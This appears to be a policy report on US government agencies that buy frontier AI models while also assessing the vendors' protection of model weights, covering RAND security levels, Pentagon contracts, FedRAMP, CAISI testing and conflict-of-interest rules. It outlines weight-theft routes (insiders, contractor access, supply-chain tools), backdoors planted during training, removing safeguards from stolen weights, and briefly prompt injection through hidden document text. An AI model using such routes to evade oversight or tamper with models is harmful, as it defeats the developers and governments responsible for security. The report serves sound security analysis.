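# Government agencies that assess the security of AI vendors they also buy from

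## What the government buys from AI developers, and what weight security is

Since 2025, US government agencies, chiefly the Department of Defense, have bought frontier AI (the most capable current models) from a small group of American companies. Some of these agencies also have to assess the same companies' security. This includes weight security, which is how well a developer protects the numbers that make up its model from theft, leakage and tampering, wherever copies exist. An agency that wants a company's product, or depends on it, has a reason to assess the company leniently, but it is much less clear whether agencies are actually lenient.

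The Pentagon has had a contract with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, since June 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to run the company's models on classified networks. In October 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and to Russell Vought, who heads the Office of Management and Budget, about the AI companies the military relies on, including OpenAI and Google. The Indian news agency IANS reported in *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* that Banks worried a malicious insider could steal model weights, expose military uses of the models or plant backdoors in them. He wanted the Pentagon to find out what counterintelligence measures the developers have, how they control employees' access, and where the gaps are. The letter identified no new espionage case at these companies. But the department would be assessing how easily a Chinese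 intelligence service could steal from its own suppliers, and bad findings would cause problems for its plans as well as for the suppliers.

### Weights and the ways to steal them

Training an AI model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model does its job well. In a frontier model, the weights can fill terabytes of storage, and they hold the results of nearly all the expensive work that goes into the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training. He still needs computing power to run the model, and he needs its architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which he may be able to work out from them. RAND put the cost of running the model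 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a little less than a word).

Customers normally reach a closed model through the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for abuse and cut people off. Stealing the weights ends that control. It also undoes much of the safety work, because whoever holds the weights can train the safeguards out, as Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on protecting AI from the most capable states, pointed out in *Security* (2025). Nobody can recall a leaked copy, and RAND counted at least one case by 2024, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked for good. If the customer is a military, the adversary presumably also gets an exact copy of something US forces use and can search it for weaknesses.

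RAND listed 38 ways to gain access to the weights and found real-world examples of the vast majority. Many are ordinary intrusions from outside, in which an attacker exploits a software flaw, steals a password, or finds a less carefully guarded copy of the weights. Some of the tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Others, such as a stock of software flaws that the software's makers have not discovered, belong mostly to states, which can use the same stock in many operations.

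An intelligence service can also bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a lot, but they generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Banks's letter cited the January conviction of a former Google engineer for economic espionage involving confidential AI technology.

Attackers can also get in through the outside software, equipment and contractors that a developer depends on. According to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), a group of unauthorized users gained access in April 2026 to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company had released only to a limited circle. They used access that Anthropic had given a contractor. The essay describes use of the model, not theft of its weights, but a contractor's account is the kind of opening that RAND warns about in its list.

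Customers can also hold a model's weights. A model can run only on machines that hold its weights, and RAND considered the case where a separate organization runs the model on its own premises. Putting a closed model on a classified military network therefore presumably means putting a copy of the weights in a facility that the developer does not fully control, so a buying agency that assesses the security of that copy is partly assessing its own security.

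### Five levels of security

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What the system can probably stop | Typical attackers | A measure that enters at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication |
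| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual professional hackers; capable groups that make only a moderate effort | Weights sit on servers only, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave |
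| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions | The few operations that the most capable states put first | Weight storage has no connection to any outside network |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. It presented the levels as rough benchmarks, not as a pass-or-fail standard for companies. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed sharply about the levels near the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously slow down a top state operation. Assessors therefore have the most latitude at the levels that matter most for a military supplier.

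There is little public evidence of where developers stand on this scale. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well below the rest. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. About a year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the companies broadly at SL3. It credited Anthropic with some steps beyond SL3, such as letting only approved programs run. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, but it does so in the network, while SL4 calls for doing it in hardware.

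Both are informed outside judgments, not audit findings. If they are about right, the developers could probably stop a criminal gang or an angry engineer working alone, but probably not a determined foreign intelligence service, which is the attacker Banks had in mind.

### The contracts and the money

The Pentagon made its main purchases through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). OpenAI won the first award in June 2025. On 14 July CDAO announced three more, for Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. All four awards are for prototypes, and the stated aim is to develop "agentic" workflows, in which software carries out a chain of tasks on its own.

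The four contracts are worth the $800 million that reports often cite only if CDAO exercises every option on every contract, as Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* noted. That figure is the sum of the contracts' ceilings, the most the agency may pay. The obligations, which are the money it has legally committed, have been far smaller. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the time of the award. The work was due to finish within about a year, and Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted that with the many big technology contracts that advertise a huge figure and guarantee little of it.

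The obligations recorded so far for OpenAI and Google are each about one percent of the contract's $200 million ceiling. HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts, still showed about $2.0 million obligated to OpenAI in a record last updated on 31 March 2026, with the end date extended by a year to June 2027. Google's award began with $1,999,998, according to the notice reproduced in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025).

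These sums do not cover everything the Pentagon spends on AI or show how much AI it uses. TechSpot reported that Anthropic's Claude models reached classified users largely through Maven, a platform run by the software company Palantir. The Pentagon can pay for a platform like that through other contracts. But the sums are small enough to suggest that direct payments would not make either side dependent on the other. Even the full $200 million would have equaled only about 2 percent of the annual revenue OpenAI was claiming in mid-2025.

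Civilian agencies have been buying on different terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, made ChatGPT Enterprise available in August 2025 at $1 per agency, which GSA (2025) called a "deep discount". Under the replacement deal, announced in September 2026, agencies pay for what they use at half OpenAI's usage prices for 27 months from 1 October, with no platform fee or minimum order. GSA says the terms changed because agencies first wanted to try the tools before committing to them, and now increasingly build them into regular operations. OpenAI says more than one million government employees already had access to ChatGPT by then.

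### Government models and classified networks

The government buys both ordinary commercial AI products and versions made for government use. Anthropic offers Claude Gov, OpenAI has ChatGPT Gov, and xAI launched Grok for Government on the day of its Pentagon contract award, as Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* reported. OpenAI also said it would make custom models for national security "on a limited basis", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*.

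An AI product labeled for government use may be just the commercial model run in a separate place. But a custom model has its own weights, which may need better protection than the commercial ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that developers should guard a model more closely if it has fewer safeguards or stronger dangerous abilities than the version sold to the public. The essay is about models that companies use internally, but its reasoning would also apply to a military version that refuses fewer requests.

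AI use inside the Pentagon has grown very fast. Its main AI platform, GenAI.mil, had served over 1.3 million defense personnel after five months, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* (May 2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. In June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that monthly AI users had gone from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months. Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026) quoted him saying he would be "shocked" if three quarters of the department were not using AI by the end of the year. The 1.3 million figure counts everyone who has ever used GenAI.mil, while the 1.5 million figure counts everyone who uses any AI in a given month. Both indicate how many people would notice if a tool disappeared, but neither measures how much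 anyone's work depends on the tools.

The most sensitive deployments are on classified networks. OpenAI agreed to one in late February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). In May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to bring their technology onto its secret and top-secret networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and the startup Reflection AI. Oracle became the eighth. Anthropic was not included because the Pentagon had formally labeled it a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over the military's use of its models. The Pentagon said more suppliers would keep it from getting locked in to one.

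The weight-security concerns differ among the eight companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply the computing environments in which models run, so they hold copies of the weights whether or not the model is theirs. Nvidia's agreement centers on its Nemotron models, which are open. Reflection AI is also working on open models, though TechSpot noted in May that it had not yet released one. Theft is a concern for closed models such as OpenAI's, but not for open models, because anyone can download their weights. Open models still need protection against tampering, since somebody could alter the copy that the military runs.

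### The agencies and their jobs

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon created in 2022 by merging earlier AI offices, buys AI for the department and supports its use across the armed services. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates prices and terms that other agencies can use. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Pentagon's electronic intelligence and code-protection agency. According to Legis1's summary of a section of the 2026 defense authorization act, Congress ordered the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI systems from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models under voluntary agreements with the developers.

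Two proposals in Congress would give the Secretary of Defense, whose department buys from AI developers, a larger role in assessing their security. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would have the Secretary assess insider and espionage risks at AI contractors within a year. In September, Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 5601, which would require large AI contractors to report to the Pentagon how they prevent the theft of model weights and to recertify that information at least every 90 days. The contractors would also have to report within 72 hours anything that poses an acute national security risk.

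The bill was in committee in October. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, it would cover companies that hold or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they also spend heavily on AI research or use a model from a company that does. The ceiling of OpenAI's 2025 award is twice that threshold, but the money obligated is far below it, so whether the award meets the threshold could depend on which figure the Pentagon counts.

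## Which security questions a buying agency answers

Banks's letter and S. 5601 both concern stolen model weights. Most of what federal agencies call AI security concerns other things, and an agency can do all of that other work thoroughly without learning whether a spy could copy the developer's weights. The term "security" covers at least four separate questions.

| Question | What a failure looks like | Where agencies mainly deal with it |
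|---|---|---|
| Are the agency's data safe in the deployed system? | An outsider reads what staff typed into a chatbot | The federal cloud review and each agency's own authorization |
| Does the model behave reliably and resist manipulation? | Text hidden in a document tricks the model into giving false answers | Agencies' testing of the models they adopt |
| Can the agency trust the supplier? | The company cuts off the service in the middle of an operation | Contract terms and supply-chain risk designations |
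| Are the developer's weights safe from theft? | An employee copies the model for a foreign intelligence service | Mostly voluntary cooperation with developers |

A vendor can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. In June 2026 the administration was shunning Anthropic as a supplier while the NSA was using the company's Claude Mythos model, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

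OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise passed the federal cloud review in April 2026. That review mainly covers the safety of agencies' data, and it didn't settle how well OpenAI protects its model weights, though nobody has shown that it protects them badly. Six months later, Banks was still asking the Pentagon to find out how AI developers, including OpenAI, control their employees' access.

Open models show even more clearly that protecting a model's weights is separate from protecting an agency's data. Anyone can download the weights of Nvidia's Nemotron models, yet an agency that runs one on an isolated server can keep its own data very safe. A spy who copies a closed model's weights generally learns nothing about what an agency's staff typed into it, unless the developer trained the model on their conversations.

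### From the vendor's evidence to an official's signature

Before a federal agency runs a computer system, one of its officials must sign an authorization to operate, accepting the risk on the agency's behalf. The official doesn't normally test anything. For commercial cloud services, most of the assessment happens once for the whole government, through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). FedRAMP is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which also negotiates the government's prices for AI.

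The vendor first decides which of its machines and services belong to the product. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025), it must list everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The vendor also maintains the list, within FedRAMP's requirements.

The vendor then collects the evidence. OpenAI (2026) described working through "Key Security Indicators", which measure how a company sets up and runs a service, and which software can partly check automatically. It also went through validation and several rounds of review. FedRAMP launched new rules in June 2026 that become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). The rules largely expect providers to define and justify their own security methods, according to *Time for a Change*, a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

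An outside firm tests the service and reports its findings. FedRAMP used to call such a firm a third-party assessment organization and now calls it an "independent assessor", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). If the service meets the requirements, FedRAMP certifies it. FedRAMP used to call this certification an authorization too, which made it easy to confuse with the agency's decision. A-LIGN, a company that does such assessments, stresses in its guide *The FedRAMP 2026 Consolidated Rules* that the authorization to operate is still each agency's own decision about risk.

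The official who signs mostly reviews documents, relying on a boundary the vendor drew and evidence the vendor collected. An outside firm's test is the main check on both. OpenAI gives agencies its scope, evidence and validation materials through an online portal. According to FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026), such information usually remains the provider's intellectual property and is not federal information, which presumably makes it harder for outsiders to get through a public records request.

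An agency can ask a vendor for more security information, but it can't easily require it. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of its agency rules published in May 2026, barred agencies from placing extra security requirements on a certified service unless the agency head or a delegate determines that there is a demonstrable need. There is a decent reason for this, since vendors would otherwise face a different checklist at every agency. But a security officer who wanted OpenAI to prove that its weights were safe before the agency adopted ChatGPT Enterprise would need approval from the agency head or a delegate.

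Classified systems come under separate rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* holds agency heads accountable for defending national security systems, and the Director of the NSA has a government-wide role as "National Manager". So when the Pentagon buys a commercial model and puts it on a classified network, it is also accountable for the security of the system the model runs on.

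### What the cloud review leaves out

FedRAMP's scope rule doesn't mention training clusters, the large groups of computers on which developers build their models. A training cluster normally handles no federal customer data, so the rule would cover it only if it were likely to affect the safety of that data.

The review does cover the machines that run ChatGPT for federal employees, because they handle federal data. These machines also hold a copy of the weights, so the vendor's defenses against intruders protect that copy too. But a thief could steal the weights from any copy, and the developer has others on research machines and in its ordinary commercial service, which can fall outside the review.

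One could still argue that the training cluster belongs in scope, because the rule covers anything likely to affect the confidentiality of customer data. Someone who tampered with a model during training might plant a backdoor that later exposed those data. The vendor makes the first judgment about whether that is likely, and Schellman, another assessment company, reads the 2026 rules as giving the provider authority over scope. Even if the argument works, it covers only tampering, because stealing the weights would not expose the federal data.

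FedRAMP limited its scope deliberately. In an earlier draft of the scope rule, it argued that assessment should cover only systems whose compromise would put federal information at risk, because including the rest would burden providers, assessors and agencies for little benefit. That is sensible for a program meant to protect federal information. It becomes a problem only if people take a FedRAMP certification as evidence that the developer's weights are safe.

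The rules on reporting incidents have the same limit. Under the 2026 rules, Davis Wright Tremaine explains, a vendor must report an incident that affects the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, or is likely to. On that wording, a foreign intelligence service could copy a company's best model without causing a reportable incident, provided it left customer data alone. (The company might have to report the theft under some other law or contract.)

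In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began giving priority to chatbots and similar AI services that met five criteria, none of which requires a vendor to store its model weights securely. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first product on the list. One criterion protects the customer's data from the vendor by requiring that any model information from training on that data not leave the customer's environment without permission. The others cover demand from agencies, availability through a GSA purchasing program, the ability to meet FedRAMP's requirements within two months, and features such as single sign-on.

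### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA's benchmarks

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order sets up tests of what AI models can do, rather than how well developers protect them.

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process (secret standardized tests) for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Roughly, the tests would measure how well a model can do tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The order leaves it to the Director of the NSA, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, CISA and others, to set the threshold and decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

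Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building would count. If it would, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This is voluntary, and nothing in the order may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight. That seems right in the sense that the NSA can rate a model without the developer's consent. But the order does not require developers to hand over unreleased models, so if a company refused, the NSA would presumably have to wait until it could get access some other way. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part,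 if officials define "covered" too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

The NSA's benchmarks measure a model's capabilities, so its score would be the same whether the developer kept the weights on an unlocked laptop or in a vault. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) likewise describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier AI capabilities before deployment.

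The order does mention cybersecurity and insider risk, in the clause about giving the government access to a model. That access is subject to "appropriate" protections against these risks, along with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. These terms are probably meant to reassure developers about what happens to their models once officials have access. Developers have reason for concern, since the Congressional Research Service noted that federal systems may themselves become a target if they gather sensitive details about many models.

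Another passage sets out a general policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. The sections after it direct agencies to strengthen their own systems, create a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and prioritize prosecuting criminals who use AI. The clearinghouse might help developers fix security flaws, but no section directs anyone to inspect a developer.

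The benchmarks could help with weight security, because the NSA's ratings would show which weights need the strongest protection. But the order doesn't require a developer to protect a covered model any better than other models.

### What CAISI tests

CAISI's agreements with developers are also about the models. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

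NIST, CAISI's parent institute, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI tests models before release and sometimes afterwards. Developers frequently give it versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can find out what a model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

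The announcement describes the aim as assessing capabilities and advancing "the state of AI security". It mentions research, sharing information and voluntary improvements to products. It doesn't mention auditing a developer's data centers, checking its employees or testing whether an intruder could reach the weights. The agreements may go further, but the work CAISI has publicly described is model evaluation.

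The stripped-down version used in these tests also gives developers something more to protect, and someone has to guard it during an evaluation whether it is on the company's machines or the government's.

### The same weights in two places

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which does research on nuclear weapons, announced in August that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share the model for work that included studying how plutonium ages. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* had set out the company's plan to work with Microsoft to put an "o-series" model on Venado.

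The journalist Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, described an OpenAI representative arriving in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the model's weights. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes the passage.

In 2025, OpenAI was also offering o3 to ordinary customers from commercial data centers. Assuming the weights in both places were the same, or nearly so, whether the model is secure depends a lot on which security question one is asking.

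The laboratory's data are probably much safer than they would be in the commercial service. Researchers' questions about plutonium stay on the classified network, so someone who broke into OpenAI's systems wouldn't get them. The laboratory also depends less on OpenAI, which presumably can't switch off a copy on a network it doesn't control. But running the model on a classified network doesn't make it more reliable, because the weights are the same. An attack that works on the commercial model will probably work on the laboratory's copy too, if the attacker can get text into its input.

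The risk of theft depends mostly on the least secure copy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a foreign intelligence service has a 1 percent chance per year of stealing the weights from Los Alamos and a 10 percent chance of stealing them from the company, and that the two chances are independent. Its chance of getting at least one copy is 1 − (0.99 × 0.90), or 10.9 percent. If Los Alamos made its copy impossible to steal, that chance would fall only to 10 percent, but if the company halved its own risk, it would fall to about 6 percent. The laboratory could therefore protect the briefcases and the network very well and still barely change the chance that a foreign state obtains o3.

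Tampering is a bit different because its effect on Los Alamos depends on when it happens. If somebody altered the weights before they were carried there in briefcases, the copy on Venado would be altered too. If somebody altered OpenAI's own copies later, the one on Venado would be unaffected until its next update.

The enclave's security would be nearly all that matters if a laboratory trained a model further on classified data. The resulting weights might exist only on the laboratory's own network, in which case the security of the company's data centers would have little effect on whether anyone stole them. The Los Alamos announcement describes running o3 but not retraining it.

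Los Alamos can inspect Venado at any time, but it would need OpenAI's consent or a contractual right to inspect the company's data centers. The laboratory's announcement doesn't describe how OpenAI guards its other copies of the weights. FedRAMP probably wouldn't help either, because its scope rule excludes software that a vendor delivers for installation on an agency's own systems, and the weights on Venado look like software of that sort. The program also wasn't built for classified nuclear research.

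### Weight security as a condition of purchase

FedRAMP's scope rule, Executive Order 14409 and CAISI's announcement don't make any purchase conditional on an assessment of how well the developer protects its weights, and they don't record any agency doing such an assessment before buying. The same is true of the main policy for military and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed three days after the executive order.

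NSPM-11 does deal with theft. It tells the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. The agencies might share intelligence about threats, help vet employees, run joint exercises in which experts play the attacker, or help strengthen data centers. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* reads this part as voluntary. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) put it more strongly, saying the memo directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. Officials who help vet a company's staff may well learn a lot about the company's weaknesses, but a company can decline the help and still sell to the government.

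The memorandum is much firmer about other risks. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that national security staff depend on, degrade it, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This covers a supplier that shuts the system off and an enemy who tampers with the weights, but not an enemy who secretly copies them, since the government's system keeps working as before. Agencies must also protect the confidentiality of AI systems across the "national security enterprise", but the memorandum defines that enterprise as government agencies, so this duty covers a copy at Los Alamos much more clearly than a copy in OpenAI's data center.

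The memorandum also gave the Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to draft a strategy with baseline AI security practices. These practices too are for the national security enterprise, so they would bind developers only if agencies wrote them into contracts. The reporting duty in S. 5601, by contrast, would bind large contractors directly.

Some agency may also already do this out of public view. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex, the contracts for classified networks may contain security clauses, and Congress can set requirements in its annual defense authorization acts. The August 2026 defense news report *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes work with AI companies on secret safety measures. That work may or may not include checks on weight security.

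Given the gap in the public documents, one should look for bias in what an agency chooses to assess, not only in its findings. An agency that never assesses a vendor's weight security can't produce a lenient finding about it, but its stake in the vendor could still influence whether it assesses weight security at all. This would be much harder to detect than a lenient finding, because there would be no finding to compare with the evidence.

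## What a conflict of interest is when the assessor is an agency

An institutional conflict of interest exists when an organization's own goals could improperly influence a judgment that others trust it to make. Bias is a systematic shift in findings caused by the assessor's stake rather than the evidence. A conflict is a fact about the assessor's position, so an agency can have a severe one and still report exactly what it found. An agency might also skip an assessment, or produce a lenient one, for reasons unrelated to its stake in the vendor.

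Suppose the Pentagon concludes that a vendor protects its model weights well, and a year later a foreign intelligence service copies them. The official in charge of the assessment may have owned shares in the vendor. The usual remedy for a personal financial interest like this is to take the official off the case. Or the vendor may have spent years lobbying the agency and hiring its former staff, until officials saw most things the way the company did. When this happens to a regulator, it is called regulatory capture.

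The assessors may also have missed something. Honest errors go in both directions and sometimes make good security look bad, whereas a biased assessor's errors mostly favor one side. Or the assessors may have described the weakness accurately, and a senior official may have deliberately taken the risk of using the product anyway. That might be a terrible decision, but it doesn't make the finding wrong.

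An office that assesses an AI vendor has an institutional conflict of interest if it exists to get AI into use, its staff believe in that job, and a bad finding would get in the way. This is true even if nobody owns shares in the vendor and the vendor doesn't lobby. Replacing the staff wouldn't help much, because their successors would have the same job.

### The allegations about Musk and xAI

Public suspicion about the Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts has mostly concerned personal interest. Elon Musk owned xAI, and earlier that year he had led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. Fortune (2025) reported that the order creating DOGE subjected him to conflict-of-interest laws but let him serve without publicly disclosing his financial holdings.

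In the first allegations, made in May 2025, three people said DOGE was expanding its own use of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to analyze government data, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Musk’s DOGE expanding his Grok AI in U.S. government, raising conflict concerns* (2025). Reuters added that this might violate conflict-of-interest laws. The law professor Richard Painter said much depended on whether Musk had taken a direct part in the decisions, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Richard Painter Quoted by Reuters About Musk’s Possible Conflict of Interest* (2025). Reuters also reported that DOGE staff had told officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use Grok before the department had approved it. A department spokesperson denied that DOGE had pushed employees toward any particular tool, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported: DHS to use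 Musk's Grok AI tool for data analysis*.

A congressional letter published by Representative Don Beyer's office warned of self-dealing. It cited a report that a DOGE staffer who also worked for Musk's SpaceX had built an AI assistant for DOGE on a model from xAI, also a Musk company. The letter also argued that Musk stood to profit from government data that his competitors couldn't get.

Then, in July, xAI won its Pentagon contract. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about it in September. A former Pentagon contracting official had said that the contract "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months, according to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”* (2025). Her office's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025) also cites reports that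 nobody had considered xAI for such contracts before March 2025. Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, and whether DOGE had reviewed it.

According to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*, the Pentagon didn't publicly address the allegation, saying only that it answers congressional letters "directly to the author", and xAI didn't respond to a request for comment. In March 2026, Warren (2026) asked for all communications between the department and Musk or xAI about a later agreement to use Grok on classified systems. By July, Warren (2026) was still complaining that the Pentagon had given Congress almost no details of its AI contracts.

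There is little public evidence that Musk influenced the award. The claim that xAI joined late seems to come largely from one former employee, whose account Warren took from NBC News. By the time of the award in July, Musk had fallen out with President Trump, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* noted, which makes a favor to him then less plausible. But the falling-out has little bearing on March, when officials had reportedly begun to consider xAI and Musk was still in government. A late addition could also have an innocent explanation. CDAO presented the awards as a way to bring in leading American AI developers, and a new administration may have wanted a longer list.

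The allegations, if all true, would show that someone improperly influenced a purchase. They wouldn't show that anyone softened a finding about xAI's weight security, because no public record shows the Pentagon making such a finding before the award. Removing Musk from the decision also wouldn't have removed the institutional conflict, because CDAO's stated mission would still have been to speed up the adoption of AI.

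### Rules for contractors and auditors

US procurement law recognizes that an organization's stake can distort its judgment, but it applies the idea to contractors. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026) aims in part to prevent conflicting roles that "might bias a contractor's judgment". A company can't get a contract to evaluate its own products, or a competitor's, without safeguards to keep it objective. In one of the subpart's examples, a regulator that hires a contractor to help process license applications should bar it from advising any of the applicants at the same time.

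If the Pentagon hired OpenAI to evaluate rival chatbots, the contract would need safeguards. If the Pentagon office that promotes chatbots evaluated them itself, the subpart wouldn't apply, because it covers contracts and not an agency's own staff. Even for contractors, the head of the buying agency or a delegate can waive the rules after deciding that applying them wouldn't be in the government's interest.

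Lawyers call this kind of conflict "impaired objectivity", a phrase that comes from case law and isn't in the subpart, according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*. In January 2025 the Pentagon, GSA and NASA proposed a formal definition in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025). It would have covered any entity with "financial or other interests" that gave it an incentive to offer the government less than impartial advice. This definition, too, was for contractors, but the words "or other" matter here because an agency that needs a vendor's product usually has no financial interest in the vendor.

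The proposal would also have let contracting officers accept the risk of impaired objectivity if they judged that the benefits of using the contractor outweighed it. Fox Rothschild noted that the administration's later rewrite of the procurement rules didn't adopt the proposal. Since 17 February 2026, Pentagon contracting officers have used a revised version of the surrounding rules, as the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* directs. The older text is therefore a better guide to the principle than to the Pentagon's current wording.

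Auditing standards apply more closely to agencies, because many auditors work for the government. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, publishes the standards that government auditors follow. The current edition is *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), and the major changes GAO listed in it concern quality management and financial audits rather than independence.

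GAO tells auditors to look for several kinds of threat to their independence. A self-interest threat exists when a financial or other interest could improperly influence an auditor's judgment. A self-review threat exists when auditors would judge work that they or their organization did earlier in another role. GPO's *GAO Releases New Government Auditing Standards for 2024* gives the example of an organization that prepared the data it is now auditing.

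Under GAO's *Generally Accepted Government Auditing Standards Conceptual Framework for Independence*, an auditor who finds a significant threat to their independence must apply safeguards and then assess whether the safeguards have reduced it to an acceptable level. If they haven't, the auditor must not proceed. The standards address conflicts of interest, which are relatively easy to see, so that auditors can act without evidence of bias, which is hard to get.

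CDAO would have trouble passing this test if it assessed the weight security of the companies it chose in 2025, because it has an interest in adoption and would be reviewing suppliers it had picked itself. But the standards are for audits, and deciding whether to sign an authorization is not an audit. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2002) barred auditors from making management decisions, and an authorization is a management decision. By the auditors' logic, an official with a stake in the product can decide whether to accept a risk. The conflict arises when the same official, or someone who answers to that official, also decides how big the risk is.

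### Accepting a risk and misjudging it

A calculation shows how those two decisions differ. Let p be the probability that a vendor's protection is inadequate, D the cost of refusing the vendor, and L the loss if someone steals the weights. For simplicity, assume that inadequate protection always leads to theft and that refusing the vendor would prevent the whole loss. Clearing the vendor then has an expected cost of p × L, and refusing it costs D. An agency that wants to keep costs down clears the vendor when p × L is less than D, or equivalently when p is less than D/L.

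| Situation | D | Loss the agency counts | Agency clears the vendor if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency counts the whole loss | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| The agency bears, and counts, only part of the loss | 10 | 40 | 25% |
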